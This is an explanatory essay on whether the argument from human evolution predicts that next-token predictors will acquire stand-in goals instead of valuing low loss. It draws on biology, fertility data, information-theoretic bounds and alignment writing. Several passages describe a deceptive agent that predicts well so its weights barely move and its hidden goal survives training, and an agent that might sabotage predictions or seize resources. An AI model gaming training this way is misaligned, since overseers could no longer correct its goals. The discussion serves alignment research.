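# Where the comparison with evolution fails for next-token predictors: inclusive fitness and prediction loss

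## What does the argument from evolution say about a next-token predictor?

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, the argument from evolution is an inference from human evolution to the likely results of training a neural network. Natural selection shaped humans by one measure, reproductive success in a broad sense, but people do not care about that measure for its own sake. They care about food, sex, friends, their children and music. According to the argument, a neural network that engineers shape by one measure will probably not end up caring about that measure either.

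Large language models are an awkward case for the argument from evolution. Their training begins with a long stage that scores the network on how well it predicts the next piece of text. In later stages, developers reward helpful answers or solved tasks instead. Taken at face value, the argument implies that a network does not come out of the prediction stage wanting to predict well. How much weight this deserves depends on how closely prediction training resembles natural selection. They differ in at least four ways: feedback arrives on every token, training computes the loss on the network's own output, a network has no lifetime of learning separate from selection, and its training text describes the objective.

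### Inclusive fitness and prediction loss

Biologists measure reproductive success by inclusive fitness, which is an individual's genetic contribution to later generations through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through its effect on relatives' offspring. A woman shares half her genes with a child and a quarter with a niece. If she raises two children and her help lets her sister raise two more than the sister would have alone, her contribution is 2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1.5 copies of her genes.

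A next-token predictor is a network trained to predict which token comes next in a text. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Before training, a program cuts a huge body of text into tokens from a fixed list, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The network is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes the text so far and produces a probability for every token on the list, and these probabilities add up to 1.

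Suppose the recorded text runs "The capital of Peru is Lima, a city on the coast", and the network has reached "is". It gives "Lima" a probability of 0.5, "Cusco" 0.3, and scatters the rest. The prediction loss, which the field calls cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next:

$$\ell_t = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the recorded text and $\theta$ stands for the weights. With natural logarithms the loss on "Lima" is about 0.69. Had the network given "Lima" 0.9, the loss would have been 0.11, and at 0.01 it would have been 4.6. The training objective is the average over all $T$ positions:

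$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A network cannot lower this average by being overconfident. If "Lima" follows in half of the texts that begin this way, the average loss is lowest when the network gives it a probability of exactly 0.5.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. For each weight, the computer calculates how much the loss would change if that weight were slightly different. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. In the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) writes this step as $\Delta\theta = -\epsilon\,\partial J/\partial\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ is a small step size. Training repeats the step on many batches of text.

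During training, after the network predicts the word after "is", the next input contains the recorded word, "Lima", even if the network had put most of its probability on "Cusco". A bad guess increases the loss at its own position but doesn't change the rest of the text. (In practice the computer handles all the positions in a passage at once, which is possible only because the whole passage is there from the start.) The network's own choice of word becomes part of its next input only when somebody uses the finished network to write.

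### The argument in steps

The best-known short version is point 16 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2022. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave it a chapter in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and an online supplement fills in the biology. Put together, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

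1. Over a very long time, natural selection scored human ancestors on one exact and simple quantity, inclusive fitness.
2. The score depended on what bodies and behaviour achieved. Any motive that led to the right behaviour in the ancestral environment did equally well.
3. Motives for things nearer at hand, such as sweet food, were easier for selection to produce than a motive for fitness.
4. Humans therefore acquired motives for the nearer things and do not value fitness as such. When they gained new options, the two came apart, as contraception shows.
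5. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the relevant respects: it changes inner parameters according to outward results, and it tends to take whatever improves those results most easily.
6. So a network that engineers train hard on an exact objective will probably not come to value that objective. It will value other things that went along with the objective during training.

Step 3 provides most of the explanation. The supplement's page *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues for it with the example of squirrels. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes would need a brain that understood winter, hunger, mating and the links between them. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them had such a brain, and an urge to hide nuts worked well enough without that understanding. On this account, human taste has a similar history. To make people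 want nutrition, selection would have needed genes for the concept of health, for knowing which foods are healthy, and for connecting both to appetite. Connecting the taste of sugar to an existing reward system was much simpler.

Step 2 is related to point 21 of *AGI Ruin*, which describes an asymmetry between beliefs and goals. A creature with a false belief makes wrong predictions and does worse as a result. But training does not penalize a goal that agrees with the objective in every training case, however far it would diverge elsewhere. Prediction training is an extreme case of the first half of this asymmetry, because the loss directly measures wrong predictions, so gradient descent should be very good at removing false beliefs about text. But it removes them by changing the network's output probabilities, and two networks with the same output probabilities get the same loss even if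 their goals differ.

Yudkowsky grants that the human case is a single data point, but he gives it great weight because it is the only observed case of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence. One case can show that an outcome is possible, but showing that it is likely requires the mechanism in step 3 to carry over, as step 5 asserts. It is also open to doubt whether selection scored humans so cleanly on fitness, and whether humans fail to value it. Yudkowsky expects readers to look for reasons why gradient descent is different, and he advises suspicion of those reasons. That seems fair as a warning against wishful thinking, but it does not settle whether a particular difference affects the mechanism.

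### From helpfulness to prediction

People normally use the argument to predict that AI systems will end up with goals their makers did not intend. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay critical of the book, takes it to claim that alignment methods based on gradient descent are doomed. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes a system whose developers want it to be helpful and train it by getting people to express approval. With more power over its surroundings, such a system might drug people to make them express happiness, or pursue something as remote from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares emphasizes the change of circumstances, saying that a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one when they invented fast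 food. In each of these examples the objective is decent, or close to it, and the problem is that the system doesn't adopt it.

The same reasoning implies, though people draw this conclusion less often, that a next-token predictor will not want low prediction loss. Low loss is about as exact and simple an objective as training ever uses, so point 16 applies to it. But hardly anyone hopes for a network that wants low loss. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a long study of how to use language models safely if they are only predictors, considers an agent that cares about accuracy over the long run. Such an agent might make some poor predictions on purpose so that later ones become easier. In the extreme case, it might turn the world into a supercomputer for making good predictions, which the paper assumes a pure predictor would never try. If the argument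 from evolution holds for predictors, it offers some reassurance on this point, but none about the other things a network might want.

Hanada's lecture notes apply the argument to prediction. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for good answers, for example by planning, and Hanada writes that one can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including a next-word predictor. Nothing then guarantees that the model's objective matches the loss, because the two need to agree only on the training data. Hanada compares this to a classifier of cats and dogs that gets its training pictures right by treating every white animal as a dog, and then discusses humans, contraception and the taste for sweet food. Hanada claims no originality, so the notes are better evidence that the argument has become standard than that it is true. Their conclusion is also weaker than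 Yudkowsky's, because matches could be common even if nothing guarantees them.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss text prediction on another page of the supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, where they ask whether a network that predicts friendly people becomes friendly. They think it doesn't, because a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. But this argument concerns the goals of the people in the text. A network that shares none of those goals might or might not value the accuracy of its own predictions.

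Humans and predictors also differ at step 6. Humans plainly have wants, so the only question about them was which wants selection had given them. A network that computes probabilities may have no wants at all. In that case, the conclusion would be right that the network does not value low loss, but wrong that it values something else instead.

### Nine structures and four outcomes

Hubinger and colleagues list nine possibilities for what else could be going on inside a network that predicts text well. Several of their descriptions use the word "camera" for the whole route from the world to the data: what people write, what reaches the internet, what the developers collect and filter, and how a program cuts it into tokens.

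| Internal structure | What the network would be doing |
|---|---|
| Agent minimising its cross-entropy loss | Choosing the output it expects to score best against the text in the training set |
| Agent maximising long-run predictive accuracy | Choosing outputs for accuracy over many predictions, sacrificing some of them if that helps |
| Deceptive agent seeking power | Predicting well so as to get through training with some other goal intact |
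| General inductor | Weighing many hypotheses about what process generates its data, and predicting from the mixture |
| Predictive model of the world | Working out what a fixed physical source, such as certain websites from 2015 to 2022, would show next |
| Loose collection of heuristics | Applying many separate rules of thumb |
| Generative model of token transitions | Reproducing which tokens tend to follow which |
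| Simulator of humans | Picking a person from a repertoire and continuing as that person would |
| Proxy-aligned agent | Pursuing something that accompanies good prediction, such as grammatical correctness |

The paper keeps five of these and discards four, because it considers only networks that predict well enough to carry the skill over to other cognitive tasks at human level or above. It discards loose heuristics because predicting agents such as humans should take some optimisation inside the network. It discards token transitions and the simulator of humans because, as the first part of the series argues, what a person writes depends on that person's surroundings, so a strong predictor has to model the rest of the world as well as the writer. It discards the proxy-aligned agent because pursuing a proxy should eventually give worse predictions than aiming at prediction directly, and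 it treats the prediction task as simple enough for further training to close the gap.

The argument from evolution makes a proxy-aligned agent the expected result, so it conflicts with dropping that agent from consideration. Hubinger and colleagues accept that such agents are plausible early in training. They are confident that the proxy will later disappear because they expect training to catch the cases where proxy and prediction disagree, but natural selection evidently did not catch all the equivalent cases in humans. The proxy-aligned agent has to stay in consideration, because excluding it from the start would assume that prediction training differs from evolution in the way under dispute.

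For the comparison with evolution, what matters about each structure is whether the network has a goal and how that goal relates to the loss. Sorted that way, the nine come down to four outcomes:

1. **Low loss as an end.** The network has a goal of its own, and that goal is low prediction loss. The agent minimising its cross-entropy loss belongs here, and so does the agent maximising long-run accuracy.
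2. **Stand-in goal.** The network has a goal that went with low loss in training but is a different thing. This is the proxy-aligned agent, and the literature's word for the goal is "proxy".
3. **Low loss as a means.** The network has an unrelated goal and predicts well because that serves it. This is the deceptive agent.
4. **No separate goal.** The network computes predictions and has no goal that these serve. The general inductor, the world model, the heuristics, the token transitions and the simulator all fit.

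A stand-in goal is easy to confuse with low loss as a means to another goal, because in both cases the network has a goal other than prediction. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish them by their effect on accuracy. An agent that directly pursues a stand-in goal loses some accuracy wherever that goal and prediction diverge, while an agent that predicts well in order to survive training need not lose any. Hanada's formula for the gradient step shows why the second strategy could work. If the output already matches the training target, the loss and its gradient are small, so the weights hardly move and the network's goal stays roughly the same. The strategy does require a goal that extends beyond the present prediction, and situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and how it is being trained or used.

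It is harder to tell a predictor that has low loss as its goal from one that has no separate goal. Hubinger and colleagues group the loss-minimising agent with the general inductor and the world model as non-deceptive predictors, and all three might give the same probabilities on ordinary training text. An agent that wants accuracy over the long run has a reason to make later text easier to predict, so its behaviour would differ where its output can affect that text. An agent that cares only about the loss on the present token has no such reason, and may differ only on inputs from outside training, where it would still predict whatever it thinks the training set would have contained.

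According to the argument from evolution, training a next-token predictor will probably produce a stand-in goal and is unlikely to produce a network that wants low loss as an end. Differences between evolution and prediction training can undermine this conclusion in two ways. Some change the mechanism that produced stand-in goals in humans, and so point towards a particular outcome. Others only make humans a poorer guide. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone who had never considered the human case gave low loss as an end a probability of 20%, and lowered it to 5% after learning about humans. A difference that makes humans a poorer guide is a reason to move back towards 20%. Going above 20% requires a positive reason to think this kind of training would produce a network that wants low loss. Selection works on a population while gradient descent adjusts a single network, but on its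 own this difference only makes humans a poorer guide.

The same difference can be put to both uses. Yudkowsky and Soares note that selection had to build a brain through a small genome (about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive), whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They infer that selection had to favour simple devices, including real friendship, and that a network with room for vast numbers of conversational patterns can produce friendly talk without real friendship. They therefore expect networks to lack the particular stand-in goals that humans acquired. A reader could accept all of this and still conclude that the human record is a poor guide to which of the four outcomes a network will reach.

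## Were humans selected for fitness, and do they fail to value it?

The argument from evolution rests on the claims that natural selection favored inclusive fitness in human ancestors and that people still do not value inclusive fitness for its own sake. Critics have disputed both. The second is easier to check, because people's choices show what they value.

### What people would refuse to trade

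Most people have never heard of inclusive fitness, but they could care about it under another name, such as family. Soares has proposed thought experiments to test whether they do. Suppose somebody offers to kill you now and replace you with an entity, made from your atoms, that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. If you valued only inclusive fitness, this would be about the best offer you could get. Soares expects you to find it abhorrent. He would accept a replacement that pursued his own considered values, though partly because he would expect it to bring him back.

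In another example, your children move from biological bodies to silicon and no longer have genomes. Someone who cared about genes would think that nearly everything worth protecting had been lost, but Soares doubts that parents would see it that way. He also imagines an operation that removes your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and installs a module that does the same useful work by calculation, such as getting you to settle somewhere safe with plenty of food. Even if the surgeon also offset any loss in your attractiveness to mates, you would probably refuse.

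These cases show that inclusive fitness is neither the only thing people value nor the main one. They are weaker evidence that people don't value it at all, since someone who cared a little about their genes and a lot about staying alive would also refuse to die. Soares claims only that people regularly trade fitness off against other things.

### Organisms that carry out adaptations

Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of selection, reached a similar view from biology. They use the term adaptation for an inherited feature that spread because it helped ancestors with some recurring problem. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". The Alignment Forum's page *Adaptation Executors* quotes the sentence along with their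 reason, that selection cannot adjust one organism's behaviour to suit the particular situation it is in. The chapter's model case of an adaptation is the eye. Selection kept accidental changes that improved sight, and over many generations these built up into a lens, an iris and brain circuits that detect edges, which all serve fitness though none of them represents it.

*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) describes an adaptation that misfires. Inbreeding harms offspring, so selection favoured avoiding sex with close relatives. Among human ancestors, the children someone grew up with were usually kin, so long, close contact in the first years of life was a sign of kinship. People seem to have a mechanism that responds to such contact by reducing later sexual interest. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from a very early age and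 later showed little sexual interest in one another, although they would have made suitable partners.

Tooby and Cosmides explain this without a hidden advantage. They think the mechanism is doing what it always did, but with unusual input. A researcher who thinks of people as maximisers of fitness has to look for an advantage, and they parody that search by suggesting that strangers may be easier to deceive. They call it an error to treat the "goal" of evolution as the goal of the organism. Symons (1990) similarly concludes in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that measuring whether present behaviour raises fitness cannot test a hypothesis about how the mind works.

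Austin Hughes, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote as an opponent, held that a biological explanation of widespread current behaviour must appeal to its contribution to inclusive fitness now. Low's *A Biologist's Perspective on Human Evolutionary Demography* credits the assumption of fitness maximisation with major advances in the study of population data. Those advances are compatible with adaptation-execution, because researchers can use the assumption to predict how many children people have in many societies even if it doesn't describe what any of those people want.

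The kibbutz case supports the claim that people do not value fitness as such, but it gives less support to the idea that some other goal takes its place. Tooby and Cosmides think some psychological mechanisms do pursue goals, but nobody has the goal of losing interest in childhood companions. If prediction training works like selection here, it might leave a network with many mechanisms that don't pursue goals, and no separate goal.

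### Small families in Sweden

Contraception is the usual example of people departing from fitness, but having a small family might still increase long-term fitness. Parents of two can spend more on each child than parents of six. If the children become richer and pass on the advantage, the smaller family could eventually have more descendants. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, using 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They used a national register to trace these people's biological descendants born up to the end of 2009.

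They then estimated each original person's long-run fitness. For every descendant, they worked out how many more children a Swede of that age and sex, with that many children already, could expect to have. They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the original person and added up the results:

$$F = \sum_{d} r_d\, v_d$$

Here $r_d$ is the relatedness of descendant $d$ (1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and so on) and $v_d$ is the number of further children $d$ is expected to have. A grandchild expected to have 1.6 more children would add 1/4 × 1.6 = 0.4.

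The original group had 1.7 children each on average. Estimated fitness rose roughly in a straight line with the number of children, up to the largest families, so it did not peak at a moderate family size. It had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of children and 0.97 with the number of grandchildren. Members of the original group with few siblings got better school marks, went to university more often and earned more. Some of this advantage lasted as far as their grandchildren, but it didn't lead to more descendants.

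The evidence comes from one cohort in one part of Sweden, and Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data. They also counted only direct descendants, so they would have missed any help that people with few children gave to their nieces and nephews. Still, most of these people behaved in ways poorly suited to maximising their number of descendants.

Goodman and colleagues discuss Hillard Kaplan's explanation that wealth and status used to lead fairly reliably to surviving children, so selection favoured people who strove for them. In modern economies, he argues, the same striving leads to smaller families. Wealth and status would then be the kind of stand-in goals that the argument from evolution describes. Other explanations remain possible, and *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* includes a table of them. Having fewer children may also have increased fitness in the past. *When fecundity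 does not equal fitness*, a study of three generations in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland, reports a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well they did.

### Did evolution succeed with humans?

Jacob Cannell thinks it doesn't matter that many individuals fail to reproduce, as long as the species thrives. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures success by the replication of human genes and puts humans more than four orders of magnitude above a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence tended to break the link between minds and reproduction, the historical record should contain intelligent species that lost interest in breeding and died out, and he knows of none.

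One commenter on the essay replies that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not the total population, so we can learn little about that share from the number of humans. A gene might make its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of their species, while every copy of it makes all members reproduce slightly less. If the habitat supports only a fixed population, the gene spreads to everybody, even if it eventually drives the species extinct. A gene with the opposite effects disappears, although it would have helped everyone. Cannell answers that groups and species also compete, which works against selfish genes like the first in the long run. The commenter thinks competition within a species is by far the stronger force.

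The missing extinct species are not strong evidence either, because intelligence may be rare, and Cannell himself notes that nobody would be around to ask the question if failure had been too common. Another commenter points out that people who understand inclusive fitness, and know that donating eggs or sperm would raise theirs, often don't donate.

A larger problem is that Cannell measures results, while the claim at issue is about what people value, and good results leave that open.

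*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, another critical essay, argues that selection acts on heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them. An animal could make spare copies of its genome in every cell using few resources, but selection does not favour this because the copies produce no new individuals with the animal's traits. People who want descendants like themselves therefore want what selection favours. The essay concludes that humans are "somewhat" aligned with passing on their traits, because most people want there to be many people like themselves in the future.

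This weakens Soares's example of the silicon children, who could inherit their parents' traits without any DNA. It does less to weaken his example of the offer of replacement, which people would refuse whether the replacement spread their genes or their traits. Wanting humanity to continue is also a loose match for inclusive fitness, which gives a niece a definite weight and an unrelated stranger almost none. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says that human reproduction is far above chance and far below the optimum, and that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation. Someone replied that a stronger drive to have children might have left less time for other work that keeps children alive. That may be true of ancestral conditions, but the Swedish data suggest that it no longer holds.

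### Fitness as a measure of selection

The claim that selection scored humans on fitness has a different weakness. Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that it confuses a measurement with the thing measured. In his simplified example, a breeder wants light-coloured moths, and one gene with a light and a dark version controls their colour. Each moth has two copies of the gene, and 60% of all copies are light at the start.

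| Copies carried | Moths | Share the breeder accepts | Moths that breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 100% | 36 |
| One of each | 48 | 75% | 36 |
| Two dark | 16 | 50% | 8 |

If every breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the next generation receives 36 × 100 + 36 × 50 = 5,400 light copies and 36 × 50 + 8 × 100 = 2,600 dark ones. The population started with 120 light copies and 80 dark ones, so the light version has a fitness of 5,400 / 120 = 45 and the dark version has a fitness of 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. The light share rises from 60% to 67.5%.

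According to Sotala, it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness. The breeder wanted light moths, and the two figures measure how strongly that preference favoured one version over the other. If the breeder had preferred dark moths and swapped the percentages, the light version would have scored 30 and the dark one 42.5. Sotala thinks the same is true in nature. Birds eat the moths they can see, which in the sooty cities of industrial England were the light ones. Dark moths became common there, and light ones returned when the air cleared.

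In a reply to Sotala, one commenter accepts that "selected for fitness" is sloppy shorthand but disputes the comparison between the breeder and the birds. A breeder picks a colour, and that choice determines which moths are fitter. In nature, dark moths spread once soot has darkened their surroundings, because they survive and reproduce better there. Survival and reproduction therefore explain which colour wins, and they are closer to being the target than either colour is. This seems right to me about the moths, but it does not show that fitness is an exact and simple objective, as *AGI Ruin* describes it.

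Tooby and Cosmides assign fitness to genes and inherited designs, never to individuals, because the genes in one body can have different best outcomes. Some genes, for instance, pass only from mothers to their children, so having sons does not help them spread. A next-token predictor has no comparable conflict, because gradient descent adjusts all of its weights to lower the same loss.

### What a fixed formula changes

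Sotala contrasts shifting selection with training an image classifier, where engineers reward the same thing throughout. He concludes that an AI should be more likely than a human to keep doing what it was selected to do. Prediction training looks like the clearest case of a constant reward, since the loss formula never changes during training.

But fitness also has a fixed formula, which divides copies in the next generation by copies in this one. The same formula gave opposite results under the breeder's two colour preferences. The traits that score well vary in nature, and they vary in prediction training too. Raising the probability of "Lima" lowers the loss after "The capital of Peru is" and raises it after "The capital of Chile is". Someone could describe the loss as Sotala describes fitness, as a measure of how strongly training favours each internal feature, such as keeping track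 of which country a sentence is about.

The commenter who defended reproduction as the target makes a similar comparison with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A tactic that beats weak opponents early in training stops working once the opponents learn to defend against it. Sotala answers that winning was rewarded throughout, whereas selection sometimes reverses completely. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote can kill off their rivals, but once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that stop. But one could equally say that reproduction was rewarded throughout.

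A better reason to distinguish the cases is that selection pressures can change over time, while the mixture of training text usually stays the same. Soot lasted for many generations, long enough for selection to undo much of what it had done before. Training text usually arrives in mixed order, so text about Peru and text about Chile both appear throughout, and the network needs a rule that handles both. Unlike the bacteria's rivals, recorded text doesn't change in response to what the network has learned. By the end of training, the network suits the mixture of text it was trained on, while people have tastes that suit conditions most of them no longer live in.

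The fixed formula for prediction loss makes a predictor more likely to keep predicting well on text like its training text, but it leaves open which goal, if any, lies behind the predictions. Steady conditions could help a stand-in goal survive. An animal that can reason about reproduction gains most from aiming at it directly when its surroundings keep changing, because fixed habits soon go out of date. The fixed formula therefore makes humans a poorer guide to predictors, but it is not a positive reason to expect a network whose goal is low loss.

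### The premise that survives

Sotala also questions how far humans have departed from what selection favoured. Selection gave people separate desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, among many others, and people still have these desires. People also limited their families before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 141 births, 54 of which ended in infanticide. Foragers generally want fewer children than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. On this view, modern people weigh the same desires differently because their circumstances differ.

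In the discussion of his essay, Sotala accepts a weak version of the argument and rejects a strong one. The weak version is that a process can produce a behaviour because of its consequences, and the behaviour can continue after the consequences have changed. The strong version is that humans were selected for fitness but now do things entirely unrelated to it, so an AI's behaviour will probably bear no recognisable relation to its training objective. The evidence supports his rejection of the strong version, since people still want children and mostly have them, even if the Swedish cohort had far fewer than would have maximised their descendants.

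The defensible premise is therefore narrower than the one in *AGI Ruin*. In each environment, selection spread the inherited traits that left the most copies. It produced people who want several things that used to go along with leaving copies, but who do not value inclusive fitness as such. This shows that selecting on results need not produce a mind that values the formula summarising those results. It cannot show what usually happens when engineers train a network on an exact loss, because human ancestors never faced one. Someone who thought, before considering humans, that a trained network had a 20% chance of valuing low loss as an end has a reason to lower that estimate somewhat, but lowering it to 5% would require the stronger premise in *AGI Ruin*.

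## Does feedback on every token remove the need for stand-in goals?

When an ape eats a fig, any effect on its inclusive fitness comes years later, as a slightly better chance of raising young, and is mixed with the effects of everything else the ape did. A next-token predictor gets a separate score for each token as soon as it has given its probabilities. If humans have stand-in goals because feedback on fitness is late and mixed, predictors may have little need for them.

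### Stand-in goals as saved computation

Selection can build a stand-in goal from simple parts, as with the squirrel that hides nuts without understanding winter. A stand-in goal also saves an animal a lot of reasoning, even if the animal is clever enough to do it. An ordinary child avoids stubbing its toe because it hurts, but a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that the injury would slightly lower its chance of having children some twenty years later.

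The saving matters because thinking takes time and energy. Suppose an animal has time for 100 steps of thought before it has to act, and working out that food leads to grandchildren takes 60 of them. An animal that is simply hungry can use all 100 to find food. It may leave more descendants than a rival that aims at fitness itself, even though hunger sometimes makes it eat when it shouldn't. It also avoids the mistakes the rival would make in the longer chain of reasoning.

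A stand-in goal helps only if it stays linked to fitness for long enough, so steady conditions can help it survive. Stand-ins are more useful in complex environments, which have longer chains of cause and effect and more things that could serve as stand-ins. Human writing about the world is a very complex training environment, so at first sight a next-token predictor seems like a good candidate for developing stand-in goals.

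Stand-in goals also tend to develop first. Selection and gradient descent both make small improvements to what already exists, so a part that is useful only in combination with several others usually develops late. A desire for fitness is such a part, while hunger is useful with little more than the ability to recognise food. A learner might therefore begin with stand-in goals and acquire the real objective later, once it understands enough to use it.

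### One step from output to score

A predictor only outputs probabilities, and the loss scores them directly, with no events in the world in between. As in the "Lima" example, the probabilities that the evidence supports have the lowest expected loss, whether the text is a poem or a tax form.

A network that wanted low loss would have to estimate what comes next, then choose the output with the lowest expected loss. That output is always the estimate itself, so the network can skip the second step. A child would need a long chain of reasoning to work out how hurting its toe affects its fitness, and a different chain for each kind of act, so pain is a useful stand-in. A stand-in goal would save a predictor almost no reasoning, because it would replace only a single step that always returns the estimate. Wanting low loss would not improve the predictions either.

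One objection is that working out what comes next can be very hard, so a network could learn shortcuts instead. For example, it might learn to complete "The capital of X is" with the best-known city in X, which works for Peru but gives Sydney instead of Canberra for Australia. The pressure to find such shortcuts is probably strong. In the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, one participant points out that a network has to produce its answer in a fairly short series of steps. A mutation can lead to a brain that carries out millions of steps in a row, if it uses little energy.

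But the shortcut about capitals is a rule for estimating the next token, whereas pain is a shortcut for choosing what to aim for. A network full of rules like the one about capitals would predict less accurately than it could, but it would not have a separate goal. Training can also correct the rule directly. When the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the loss is high at "Canberra", and gradient descent adjusts the weights that produced the mistake. If such cases are rare and the network is small, the rule may survive, because those weights reduce the loss more on other predictions.

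### Bits per generation and tokens per training run

Several biologists have estimated how many bits of information selection can put into a genome, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Kimura defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic make-up would arise by chance. He estimated that higher animals had accumulated roughly 10<sup>8</sup> bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian. That is about 0.2 bits a year, or 0.2 bits per generation in a species with one generation a year.

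Counting survivors suggests why the rate might be low. If two parents have 16 children and two survive to breed, selection has picked one child in eight, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Yudkowsky discussed this calculation in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* and argued for a limit of about one bit per generation in mammals. He later added that his result did not match a small computer simulation in which each couple had four children and the better half of the population survived.

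The dispute is mainly about sexual reproduction. Worden's limit, which takes this into account, is typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. In the chapter "Why have Sex?" of *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, MacKay models a population that gains roughly one bit per generation from mutation alone. Mixing the parents' genes can raise the gain to around √G bits, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, that would be about 77,000 bits per generation. The model assumes that every gene adds a fixed amount to fitness, whatever the other genes are, which poorly describes real organisms.

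A more general result comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probable state of a population away from where chance and mutation alone would have taken it. They prove that the gain in one generation cannot exceed

$$\Delta D \le k\,N\,\langle C\rangle$$

Here N is the population size and C measures how unequal the members are in expected offspring, also in bits. The angle brackets denote an average over the population's possible states. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. For example, if N were 10,000 and C were 0.01, a sexual species could gain at most 200 bits per generation.

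Hledík and colleagues also explain why Kimura and Worden found much lower limits. Both used models that leave out chance, which in effect describe very strong selection. If only carriers of a new gene can breed, the gene takes over in one generation, and the population gains one bit for each unit of C. Weak selection is up to N times more efficient because it changes the final outcome without requiring the population to follow an unlikely path.

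Regardless of this dispute, the human genome can hold at most 750 megabytes of information, or 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits. Hledík and colleagues think the real amount is probably far smaller because much of the sequence is partly random.

For comparison, large open models of 2025 were trained on roughly ten trillion tokens, to an order of magnitude. A token provides one bit of information if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and more if the probability was lower. One bit per token is a convenient average here.

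| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Kimura's estimate for selection since the Cambrian | 100,000,000 |
| Most that the human genome could hold | 6,000,000,000 |
| Ten trillion tokens at one bit each | 10,000,000,000,000 |

Prediction training delivers about 1,700 times as much information as the genome could hold, and 100,000 times Kimura's estimate. However, the first two rows give information that a genome has kept or could keep, while the last gives information that arrives during training. A network with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, can hold at most 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, about a sixth of what arrives. That is still far more than a genome can hold. The comparison also leaves out whatever a person learns after birth.

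More importantly, the total doesn't measure how much of the feedback concerns goals. Almost all of the bits concern which word follows which, and they can distinguish two goals only where those goals would lead to different probabilities. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever a lamp lights, and the lamp lights only when someone presses a button ten seconds earlier. A robot that wants lit lamps and a robot that wants pressed buttons will behave identically, and a trillion more trials with the same lamp would not tell them apart.

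### Evolving a network by random mutation

It would be easy to conclude from these numbers that selection and gradient descent are different kinds of process. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, give a reason for doubt. They study a very simple form of artificial evolution, in which a computer improves a single network as follows:

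1. Calculate the network's loss U.
2. Add a small random number to every weight. The numbers come from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
3. Calculate the loss again. If it has not risen, keep the new weights. If it has risen by ΔU, keep them with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$ and otherwise restore the old ones.
4. Repeat.

The number β sets how strict the process is, and when β is infinite the computer rejects every change that raises the loss. At no point does it calculate a gradient. Yet Whitelam and colleagues prove that when σ is very small and β is finite, the weights follow

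$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i} + \xi_i(t)$$

where $x_i$ is one weight and $\xi_i$ is random noise. Without the noise, this is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. Changes that lower the loss always survive and changes that raise it sometimes don't, so the surviving changes lean downhill on average. When the changes are small enough, the average lean is exactly along the gradient. The strictest version also moves along the gradient on average, but the size of its steps no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

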